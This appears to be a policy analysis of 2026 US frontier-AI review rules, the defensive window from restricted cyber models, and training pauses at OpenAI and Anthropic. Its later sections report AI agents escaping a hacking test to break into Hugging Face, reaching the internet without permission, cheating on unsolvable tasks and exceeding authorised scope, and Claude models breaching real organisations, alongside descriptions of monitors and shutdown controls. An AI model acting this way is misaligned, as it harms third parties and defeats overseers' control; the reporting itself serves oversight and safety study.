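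Quartz (2026) relayed the same CNBC report more tentatively, saying Gold Eagle "would" create a central body with authority over partners. According to National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), the clearinghouse carries out the part of the order about software flaws and leaves the separate part about model review unchanged, which is a reason to doubt that it had any such authority.

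CNBC's sources may have described the practice correctly but named the wrong office as being in charge. The order provides for the government to help choose trusted partners, and officials had just done so for GPT-5.6. By October Anthropic was openly describing a joint review with the government for the highest tier of its access programme. The White House's denial doesn't contradict any of this, because it concerned releases and CNBC's story was about partners. The denial is harder to reconcile with Lutnick's letter of 30 June, in which he wrote of approving Fable 5.

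### Rules the public cannot read

The framework was ready for companies to see on 4 August, three days late. Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and some smaller companies went to the White House to review it. Schwartz and Palazzolo called the text completed in *White House to Host AI Companies on Tuesday to Review AI Framework*, while Forlini (2026) called it a draft in *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. The White House did not plan to publish it, so outsiders know its terms mainly from unnamed people who attended the meetings or heard about them. The right-hand column below follows their account in Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026).

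| Question | Executive order of 2 June | Framework of August, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Which models are covered? | Those above a classified threshold of cyber capability | Closed-source models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, neither clearly defined |
| When does the government get access? | Up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners | For 30 days before release, with versions as close to the public one as possible |
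| Who is responsible? | The NSA's director decides which models are covered | Officials from across the administration review them, with no single office in charge |
| Are open-weight models included? | The order makes no exception for them | No |
| Who are the trusted partners? | The company and the government choose them together | Unclear, including whether foreign governments qualify |

Leaving out open-weight models is the weakest part of the reported design. Nobody can recall published weights, so a check before release is worth more for these models than for any other kind. Officials may have left them out because they trail the best closed models and because the US could not have made Chinese developers submit theirs. But AISI put the gap in cyber ability at only four to seven months, so an American open-weight model could reach the level that alarmed officials in June, and this framework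 would not require the government to review it before release.

The preference for nearly finished models makes sense because officials learn more from testing a model that closely resembles the one customers will get. But it also means the government gets involved late, when a company's staff may have used the model for months and the model may have helped build its successor. The framework would limit employees' access to a model during the 30 days and require detailed logs. If that applies to the developer's own staff, it would cover internal use, which other US rules hardly address, but only for a month near the end of development.

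Chris McGuire, a technology specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, called the secrecy "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Keeping the benchmark itself classified makes sense, because developers could train their models to score below a known threshold, and a published list of hacking tasks might help attackers. Neither reason justifies withholding the definition of a covered model, the timetable or the names of the offices responsible. Companies not invited to the meeting could not prepare for rules they had not seen. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reported critics' fear that the government was quietly deciding who would get a head start.

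### From summer reviews to the December deadline

Google had given the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before announcing it on 21 July. When it announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, it restricted access at first, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* (2026). Earlier that month, OpenAI had also first released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations. Restricted launches had become common, but a restriction alone doesn't show who wanted it. OpenAI had its own reason to restrict Astra, which it had rated Critical. GPT-5.6 remains the clearest case of a company limiting a launch because the government asked.

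On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, was not among them.

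The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026). Outside auditors could still watch a company's work throughout the year, including training and internal use, which a 30-day review cannot do. Their value depends on what they may see and whether they may publish it. An auditor that the company hires and can replace also has a reason to avoid displeasing it. Financial auditors have the same incentive, but legal standards and penalties help protect their independence.

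Trump created a Super Intelligence Force to oversee the policy and on 4 October named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it, according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (2026). The force's deadline for companies to hire outside auditors is 31 December. The accord is unenforceable, so a company that misses the deadline breaks its commitment but does not break the law.

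Trump did not mean any of this to slow AI down. Axios reported that after Dario Amodei's September essay, Trump said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. On the day of the accord he vowed never to "stifle" AI, a word he had also used in the June order to reject overly burdensome regulation. He could hold this position and still delay particular releases, because review delays customers' access to a model without restricting training.

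### Licensing without a statute

Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who co-sponsored a bill to regulate frontier AI, complained in June that the administration was deciding, company by company, who got the newest model. "No law. No process. No oversight," she said. Others have called the arrangement a licensing regime.

In reply, the government points first to the risk to banks, utilities and hospitals. If a new model can find flaws that their defenders don't know about, officials want to learn this before attackers have the model, and to give defenders access first. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the order as a way to protect critical infrastructure while keeping the American lead in AI. A voluntary process can also start at once and change as models do, whereas Congress might take years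 to write a statute. The release of GPT-5.6 partly supports this defence, since the public got the model after a limited preview of thirteen days.

OpenAI had no legal duty to wait for approval, and it agreed to the preview. But it agreed less than two weeks after Lutnick had shown what he could do to a company's products. Kessler later named that kind of power as a reason for the next company to submit its model "voluntarily". In practice, OpenAI's June release came close to being licensed, because officials tested the model, vetted its first customers and were satisfied before everyone else got it.

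A licensing statute would normally also give a company published criteria, a deadline, written reasons and an appeal. OpenAI had none of these. The public lacked protection too, because a developer willing to risk a dispute with the government could have released the model anyway, leaving the government to rely on export powers that might not have applied. Brad Carson, who heads a political group that favours AI safety rules, accepted that the government should be able to recall dangerous models but objected to an "ad hoc, personalized, opaque, possibly lawless approach".

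Sacks partly blamed Amodei for Washington's alarm. He said on a podcast that Amodei had come to Washington in April, "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon", and got everyone worried. Sacks conceded that the warning had some truth, because the model had advanced cyber capabilities. His complaint is fair if officials acted on Anthropic's word alone, but by late June they also had AISI's published tests of Mythos Preview and OpenAI's figures, which put Sol at a similar level.

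It is uncertain whether the government can do this work for every major model. The order relies on existing budgets, and the Congressional Research Service found it unclear what resources the technical work would need and which bodies should do it. CAISI had the most experience testing commercial models, but the order gives the decision on covered models to the NSA and involves CAISI only through consultation with its parent, NIST.

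If five companies each released a frontier model every 49 days, a new one would arrive about every ten days, and with 30-day reviews officials would have three under way at any time. Some of those models would fall below the threshold, which would reduce the number of reviews. Officials would also need new tests, because the best models soon pass the existing ones. AISI spent five months building its hardest simulated network, so a reviewer could run such a test within 30 days but would have to build it beforehand.

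## How long an access restriction works and whom it helps

The head start that Anthropic gave its partners with Claude Mythos Preview can be treated as lasting until attackers get an ability comparable to the model's. The restriction works to the extent that defenders repair flaws, and users install the repairs, before then.

### Dating the window

The clearest end point for an access restriction is the release of an open-weight model of similar ability, which attackers can run privately. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, estimates that these models trail by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. AISI tested GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and DeepSeek V4-Pro. On short cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In the simulated attack on a company network,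 it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months before it.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports in *Open-weight models*, its running list of findings, that the best open-weight models have trailed by an average of four months in general ability since January 2026. On cyber ability alone, Epoch put Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, 6 to 7 months behind. Lyptus Research found a lag of 5.7 months on offensive cyber tasks, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

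On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that it expected many other AI companies to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months, and that these companies could release them without safeguards against misuse. The forecast covered both open and closed models.

| Basis for the estimate | Lag | Date when attackers would catch up with Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general ability | 4 months from 7 April | 7 August 2026 |
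| AISI, cyber tests | 4 to 7 months from 7 April | 7 August to 7 November 2026 |
| Epoch AI, cyber ability of GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months from 7 April | 7 October to 7 November 2026 |
| Anthropic, forecast for rivals | 6 to 12 months from 2 June | 2 December 2026 to 2 June 2027 |
| AISI's lag plus a 7-month head start | 11 to 14 months from 7 April | 7 March to 7 June 2027 |

The late dates at the bottom follow from an estimate in Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in building exploits. An average lag describes how long open models take to match an ordinary new model. If open models kept to the old trend, they would need about seven more months to match Mythos Preview. AISI similarly cautioned that its figures do not predict whether open models will repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made.

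The window may have been a little longer than most of the table suggests. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, reports that the launch partners were already using the model in March, which gives them about a month more. *How far behind are open models?* compares public and private tests and concludes that the gap between open and closed models is almost twice as large as the public tests show. That would make any date based on public tests too early.

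### What open models could do by December

In August, Epoch AI judged in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* that open-weight models still lacked the abilities that OpenAI and Anthropic reserved for vetted users. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had just become the strongest open model on cyber tasks. British and American government testers found it well behind the leading US models on offensive tasks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

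GLM-5.3 came closer. Its developer, Z.ai, reported that the model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, beating Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It trailed both on ExploitBench, where a model has to turn flaws into working attacks. Both results are Z.ai's own, relayed in Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

Outside tests over the following months had similar results. The security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 multi-stage attack scenarios, and the model completed 3 of them at least once. That was the best result Irregular had seen from an open model, though still behind the leading models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

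Another testing company, Vals, built two simulated company networks and compared DeepSeek, an open model, with GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, which OpenAI offers only to approved users. GPT-6 Sol Daybreak met about 81% of the objectives and cost $17 to $46 an attempt, while DeepSeek met 73% and cost $2 to $3. The gap was wider in the harder network, where the attacker had to cross from one company into another. There, GPT-6 Sol Daybreak met 27 of 31 objectives and DeepSeek met 21. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* reports these figures, citing WIRED.

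In a November test by the Israeli firm A Security, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws planted in web applications, more than any of five closed models from Google, xAI and OpenAI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* notes that the models worked inside A Security's own agent system, and the firm tested no Anthropic model.

Eight months after the announcement, anyone could download a model that found many kinds of flaw about as well as commercial models did. The window for this skill probably lasted four to six months. The restricted models kept a lead in long attacks and difficult exploits, so the window for those may still have been open in December, though only slightly.

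Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, drew the bolder conclusion in early autumn that an open release of Mythos in April would have been more or less fine. He argued that GLM-5.3 had reached the level of Mythos and that little had changed, although anyone had been able to download GLM-5.3 for more than a month. After a rush of critical flaw disclosures in widely used software, which some called "Black October", he largely stood by the argument but admitted he was nervous about it (Lambert 2026, *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*).

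Lambert's argument depends on GLM-5.3 being as capable as Mythos Preview. Counting back from its August launch by Epoch's estimate of the lag behind closed models puts it level with those from January or February, before Mythos. If that is right, a calm September is weak evidence of what Mythos would have done in criminal hands. Black October doesn't prove the opposite either, since many disclosures can be a sign of defenders at work. Lambert's point that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack is more convincing. The end of a window seems more likely to bring a rise in the number of attacks than a single disaster.

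### What can close it early

A jailbreak can close the window even if no rival has made progress. Once Fable 5 went on general sale on 9 June, a reliable way past its filters would have ended the window two months before the earliest date in the table. The bypass that led to the June shutdown seems to have been too minor to do that. A jailbreak is hardly needed for open models, because AISI found that safeguards barely hindered its tests. A consultant told Axios that users of Russian-language forums were already discussing how easily GLM-5.2's protections fail (*China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, 2026).

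Attackers may also get into a restricted programme through a partner's account, though few such leaks are publicly documented. AW Signals' newsletter *Issue #5* (2026) mentioned in late April that a restricted hacking tool had got out of its controlled deployment, but the item is too brief to establish how much attackers gained. Theft of the weights would be worse, because the developer could not monitor the stolen copy or cut it off. OpenAI's cyber defence plan, *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026), treats preventing such theft as one of the company's most important safety controls and includes disloyal employees among the dangers.

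Competitors can also save time by training a model on the outputs of a better one, but this may work poorly for hacking. The Decoder suggested that such imitation might explain why Kimi K3 did so much worse on exploits than the leading American models. One plausible reason is that the public versions of those models refuse many hacking requests, which leaves fewer hacking examples to train on.

An access restriction also can't stop a developer from reaching the same level through its own research. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find flaws by letting it practise on cyber tasks in controlled environments. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai published the weights only after two weeks of safety evaluation with vetted security partners. This was similar to what Anthropic did, but on a much smaller scale. Two weeks is enough to fix a few urgent flaws, but hardly enough for a large organisation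 to test and install the fixes.

### Whether defenders used the time

Mosk's study is the most direct evidence so far. It uses public records of software flaws to compare 13 American organisations in Project Glasswing, including Anthropic, with Chinese technology firms, which Anthropic's terms exclude. After the project launched, the American organisations disclosed about 36 more flaws per firm each month than the comparison implied they otherwise would have, more than doubling the total. They took no longer than before to fix the flaws that people reported.

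The share of the group's flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell from 1.4% to 0.5%, largely because the firms disclosed more flaws. Disclosures rose from 29 per firm each month before the launch, according to Mediafax, to about 65 afterwards, so the number exploited fell only from about 0.4 per firm each month to about 0.3. Mosk also found no change in the number exploited when comparing the group with large firms outside China. The extra disclosures therefore do not seem to have helped attackers, which had been a worry, but there is little sign yet that attacks became rarer. Any larger benefit would come later, when attackers with better models look for flaws that have already been fixed.

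The comparison has weaknesses. Anthropic chose the firms, and Chinese companies follow different disclosure rules. The increase in disclosures shrinks to about 40% when the comparison is with 26 large non-Chinese firms, according to Mediafax. Mosk could see when a vendor fixed a flaw but not when users installed the fix.

Well-staffed vendors can fix software very fast. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reported that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined. Volunteers have been much slower, according to Anthropic's counts.

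A patch protects only the people who install it, and it can put everyone else in more danger, because attackers can study a published fix to learn what was wrong. Anthropic tested Mythos Preview on 18 recent Firefox patches, and the model built working exploits for 8 of the flaws. It also produced 8 complete attacks from 21 patches to the core of Windows. Mythos Preview was a restricted model. Epoch reported on 29 October that GLM-5.3, which is unrestricted, had turned fixes from six Firefox releases into working attacks before users received the updates, at roughly $1,000 per release. Installation therefore has to speed up along with patching.

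### A worked example

OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel with GPT-6 Cyber took 30 hours, according to Enter.co's *GPT-6 Cyber*, and cost $1.2 million, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. The Vanguard USA relays a statement that owners had patched the flaws, but Enter.co reports only that maintainers had the reports and candidate patches. Enter.co's account is easier to believe, because someone has to check that each patch breaks nothing.

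The model built exploits for 948 flaws. Suppose maintainers can check and accept 40 patches a week, and users take four weeks to install each one. Both figures are invented. If the window lasts 17 weeks, about four months, only patches accepted in the first 13 weeks reach users in time.

| Change to the example | Flaws fixed for users in time | Known flaws still open |
|---|---|---|
| None | 520 | 428 |
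| The search takes 15 hours instead of 30 | 520 | 428 |
| The search finds twice as many flaws | 520 | 1,376 |
| Maintainers accept 80 patches a week | 948 | 0 |

In this example, a better search helps only by giving maintainers a longer list from which to choose more dangerous flaws to fix first. Doubling the patching rate closes every known flaw. With a 26-week window and the original rate, users get 880 fixes in time and 68 flaws remain. Another month of restriction therefore allows about 170 more repairs, or twice as many if maintainers work twice as fast and still have flaws left to fix.

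Two mathematical models support the same point. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) treats finding flaws and patching them as separate bottlenecks. In its model, attackers already working on a flaw draw in others, so the number of attackers can grow for as long as the flaw stays open. Delay therefore does more harm than the simple count in the table suggests.

*The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) treats the release of a model as a game between a developer, a defender and an attacker. Defenders have to build and test a patch, while attackers only need a working exploit. Suppose AI cuts ten days of technical work to one for both sides, but the defender also needs 20 days for testing and installation. The attacker's total falls from ten days to one, and the defender's only from 30 to 21. Giving both sides the model on the same day therefore favours the attacker, but releasing it early to defenders can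 offset that advantage. Early release to defenders was the developer's best choice in 80 to 95% of the paper's simulated cases. The inputs came partly from language models' estimates, so this percentage is less reliable than the reasoning about the defender's extra steps.

### Organisations without access

Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Its programme had just grown to about 200 organisations, at most one in a thousand of those that would need the tools.

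Many small organisations could not have used the model anyway. OpenAI acknowledges in its plan that smaller hospitals, school districts and water utilities often lack the capacity to run such systems, and proposes to reach them through security vendors, sector bodies and government programmes. In November the company added a $1 billion subsidy programme for defenders with few resources. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) makes the related point that a small defender may be free to download an open model but unable to use it. These organisations mostly need their suppliers to fix the software and somebody to install the updates, so Glasswing can protect them without admitting them. Glasswing does not help with software they wrote themselves, or with old equipment that no supplier still maintains.

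Open-source maintainers often received reports of flaws without having access to the tool that found them. Independent researchers, who are paid for reporting flaws in other companies' software, had no access either. Mosk found that those who had worked only on the Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch and about two and a half times as many in other companies' code. This probably helped firms outside the programme, whose code got more attention from skilled researchers when others found the Glasswing firms' flaws first.

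Restrictions can also hinder defenders during an attack. When OpenAI's agents broke into the American company Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face asked American commercial models to analyse material from the attack. They refused, although their safeguards were meant to protect such victims. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* recounts that Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines.

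Foreign governments had to wait longer than American companies. All of Glasswing's named launch partners were headquartered in the United States. NATO and ENISA reportedly had access by the June expansion. An organisation that joined only then had missed eight weeks, or between a quarter and nearly half of a 4-to-7-month window. OpenAI promised in April to extend its programme to democratic allies "over time" but gave no date.

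Governments also find it hard to plan around access that another state can withdraw. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) argues that frontier AI is becoming part of national cyber defence, and that the benefits go to those who can obtain, afford and operate the best systems. The June shutdown showed allies that Washington could cut them off within hours. A government that relies on such a model therefore needs a fallback, and the obvious options are weaker domestic models or open-weight models, many of which are Chinese.

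The restriction excludes China and Russia altogether. Mosk describes the result as an asymmetry in software security between countries. But customers in countries friendly to the United States also use Huawei and Lenovo products, so some of the flaws that nobody has used Mythos to look for are on their machines too.

### Wide access or a short list

In its plan, OpenAI also argues for wide access on the grounds that attackers already have useful models and will not wait for better ones, so limiting the best tools to a few partners mostly holds back defenders. After GLM-5.2 was released in June, Saxe argued in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that attackers had gained capable open-weight agents while defenders were denied Mythos. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, read a warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an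 intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, as a sign that they no longer thought hacking ability could be confined to well-meaning users.

One argument for restricting access is that attackers can use a new tool sooner than most defenders can. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* quotes Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, as saying that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. In the same article, Papadatos, who opposes publishing the weights of dangerous models, answers that a hospital cannot adapt as fast as a ransomware gang, which changes its tactics in a week.

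Papadatos has the better argument about open weights, because a criminal gang gains far more from them than a hospital that can't run the model. But his argument doesn't justify limiting access to a short list of approved users, since a company can let thousands of vetted defenders use a model and monitor them without giving them the weights. The harm an impostor among them could do depends on what attackers can already download.

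In April, a short list of approved users made sense because attackers could download nothing close to Mythos Preview, and admitting one wrong user could have given away a lead of months. By November, a short list was much less useful. The Vanguard USA relays a TechCrunch report in which some security researchers said the limits on OpenAI's tier for defenders left them worse off than attackers using open-weight models with the safeguards removed. If they are right about their own work, the restrictions on that tier no longer serve their purpose, though those on newer and stronger models such as GPT-6 Cyber may still do so. A developer could respond by reviewing each tier whenever a stronger open-weight model appears, and admitting more defenders as the gap between open-weight and restricted models narrows.

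## Training pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped parts of their work on new models several times in the second half of 2026. OpenAI's broadest halt lasted 11 days. Anthropic's longest is a delay to its next model, which is due to last at least six weeks. Neither company is known to have stopped all its training.

| Dates | What stopped | What continued |
|---|---|---|
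| From about 20 July | OpenAI: frontier models running in research clusters where they could execute code or use tools with internet access | Work that OpenAI had reviewed and moved to safer systems |
| Two weeks, over by 18 August | OpenAI: RL training of the latest models meant for release | Other research and product work |
| From 7 August | OpenAI: work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements | Work on Astra that met them |
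| Until 28 August | OpenAI: its largest planned RL run | Smaller training runs and evaluations |
| Several weeks in summer | Anthropic: external cyber evaluations and higher-risk RL environments | RL in lower-risk environments |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI: training and evaluation of its most capable models | Security tests of the research systems |
| November to January 2027 | Anthropic: pretraining of its next frontier model | Smaller-scale research and sales of existing models |

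### The break-in and the first stops

Between 11 and 13 July, agents escaped from one of OpenAI's internal hacking tests and broke into Hugging Face. Most of the activity came from a research model that the company never meant to release, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

OpenAI had missed several chances to stop earlier. In late May an internal team saw agents using the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, but the staff on call decided that the evaluation could continue (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026). On 5 July the security team opened an incident, made repairs and let the tests resume. The people leading that response did not yet understand the extent of what the agents had done.

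On 19 July, eight days after the agents first got into Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI noticed unusual activity on its own systems and began stopping the tests. It connected the activity to the Hugging Face intrusion a day later.

The company then stopped frontier models from running in its research clusters if they could run code or use tools that could reach the internet. It also quarantined the research model's weights and delayed its large RL runs. OpenAI restored a limited way of running code "fairly quickly" and reviewed the remaining work case by case. Agents learn largely by running code and using tools, so this probably interrupted a lot of training before anyone outside the company had heard of a pause.

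### Two weeks without reinforcement learning

On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning training on the latest models "intended for deployment", apparently after the pause had ended. Sam Altman explained in a post quoted in SmarterX's *OpenAI pauses frontier AI training* that progress had become extremely rapid and that OpenAI had always said it would act if abilities outstripped safety work.

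OpenAI did not say when the two-week RL pause began or ended. If it was over by 18 August, it began no later than 4 August. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, which means the ability to attack many well-protected systems without human guidance. This timing would make the break-in a more likely trigger for the pause than the evidence about Astra, though OpenAI cited both.

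OpenAI reports that Astra played no part in the break-in. Because of the finding of 7 August, the company separately stopped any work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements. Eleven days later, a significant number of jobs were still waiting to move to more secure systems, with safety and alignment work going first.

No official ordered any of this. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* reports that a White House official said OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration it would delay the release. At a security conference the same week, a member of OpenAI's technical staff said the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security".

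OpenAI held its largest RL run the longest, restarting it on 28 August. If the hold began when the company traced the break-in to its own agents, it lasted 39 days. It is unclear whether the run was already under way when OpenAI stopped it, because the company described it as "planned" in August and "restarted" in September.

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued during the pause. On 1 September, OpenAI was still holding back some small experimental runs.

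### What OpenAI required before restarting

OpenAI now requires code written by a model to run in a stronger sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. It also rebuilt its network controls so that a breach of one component should not by itself open a route to the internet.

Before July, OpenAI had monitored many of its large RL runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not the tests from which the agents escaped. It now requires monitoring for all RL training and evaluation in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. The rule covers all use of Astra with tools. Small detectors check the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to larger AI systems, which examine the model's actions and any written reasoning available.

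OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of its system detecting a possible problem. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the work if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A dangerous run might therefore continue for about an hour after the system first detects it.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate may be too favorable, because the company had improved the monitors using what it learned from the same incident.

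The monitors use roughly 20% as much computing as running the model they watch. An RL run also uses computing to adjust the model, so monitoring should increase the run's total computing by less than 20%.

OpenAI wants "stronger evidence of aligned behavior" throughout training, but it did not specify in its announcement how much evidence would be enough. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the July test, and those made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the break-in. Agents that could not solve a task rarely gave up, and some cheated. In response, OpenAI is expanding training that rewards a model for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

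On 28 September OpenAI also argued, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. Ideally this documentation would be a safety case, an organised, evidence-backed argument about a system's risks. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration, because each new level of ability can bring behaviour that nobody predicted.

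A safety case persuades outsiders mainly because someone independent can reject it. In aviation and nuclear power, a regulator can usually do so. At OpenAI, management decides whether to accept it, overseen by a committee of the board. A written safety case would still help, because it gives the board, and later an auditor, specific claims to test. OpenAI was also rewriting the framework itself, most of which dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

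### Astra goes on sale

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, six days after restarting the large run and two days after confirming the Critical rating. Astra came from the company's largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 specialised chips, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The August pause had delayed part of its development.

A small group of testers got the most advanced cyber functions first, and more defenders were to get access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Everyone else got a version with stricter safeguards. In tests that used jailbreaks to request forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because the model doesn't refuse every such request, the company also relies on filters outside the model and stricter limits for accounts it considers risky.

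There is a reasonable argument for releasing a model soon after related models carried out a break-in. The agents in July ran without the protections that customers' models have, and OpenAI believes those protections would have prevented the incident. In a later experiment, it found that the instructions and software used in ChatGPT could make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack the systems around it. If that holds for Astra, the model was more dangerous in OpenAI's test systems than it would be when used by customers. But the experiment covered only one set of hacking tasks, and customers give models many other kinds of work.

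Fried (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, reported that the more cautious safeguards could interrupt customers' long tasks, even ones that had nothing to do with security. A ChatGPT user might be asked to review the flagged action, but for businesses that connect their own software to the model, the task would stop.

### Eleven days in September

On 20 September, a research model that OpenAI was training gained limited internet access, which the company had meant to block. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models.

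Published dates for the incident conflict, but 20 September is probably correct. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* gives 2 September, while IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese summary of OpenAI's later safety policy, gives the 20th. According to OpenAI's post of 23 October, as quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company resumed RL training and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, which puts the start of the pause on 20 September. NDTV's date is probably missing a digit.

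This halt was wider than the August one, since it covered evaluation and internal use as well as RL training. OpenAI also acted much faster. By the 11-day count, it stopped work on the day of the incident, whereas in July it had taken eight days to notice that anything was wrong. But the stronger isolation it had built in August failed within weeks of the large run's restart.

During the halt, OpenAI used teams of AI agents to attack its own research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws and misconfigurations, which the company fixed before restarting training. One flaw was in Brotli, a data compression tool that many websites depend on, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Frontier training resumed without live internet access.

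During the halt, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). Restricting its hacking functions to vetted customers, as with the first Astra, would not have solved this problem, because a model that oversteps its instructions can do so for an honest customer too. OpenAI continued the series, and on 1 December AISI published its tests of GPT-6.2 Astra.

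### From a pause to standing rules

In November OpenAI made several of its restart conditions permanent policy. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment.

OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access. If monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, the work stops automatically, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report from 日本時事新聞. For other problems, a system called Control Room can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, though deciding whether to give that order may take most of an hour before that. OpenAI built this control into the shared systems that run its models, so researchers do not have to build their own for each experiment.

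The rules loosen once a model moves from training to internal use. Employees can then connect it to the wider internet, the company's messages and its code. IT之家 reports that OpenAI relies more on the model's alignment and on real-time monitoring at this stage. Those protections have worked at least once. OpenAI describes a model built to work by itself for very long periods that misbehaved in ways earlier tests had missed. Because only a few people were using it, under monitoring, the company could pause access, write new tests and strengthen the safeguards before restoring access. A short pause like this is easier to order than a halt to the largest training run because less is lost.

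### Anthropic's stops

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured security tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, Anthropic said it had halted external cyber evaluations and, for several weeks, paused its higher-risk RL environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks.

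The choice of what to stop makes sense, because a model practising with powerful tools can do harm that a model answering exam questions can't. In February, Anthropic had loosened its general pledge to pause, so the stop also shows that a company may pause without being required to.

Anthropic then delayed pretraining its next frontier model from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei's explanation that the company had decided the next generation needed better alignment and security than it had at the time. Amodei wrote that neither an incident nor a credible suspicion of one had caused the delay.

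OpenAI had paused RL, whereas Anthropic postponed pretraining, which may delay everything later built on the new model. Rojas (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that customers noticed nothing at first because the current models stayed on sale.

Anthropic is using the time mainly to protect its model weights from theft and improve alignment. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security projects and is now moving more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders. It has built tightly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and is replacing outside software with its own. These changes could slow the company beyond the six weeks, since the people it moved came mostly from the teams that train and run frontier models.

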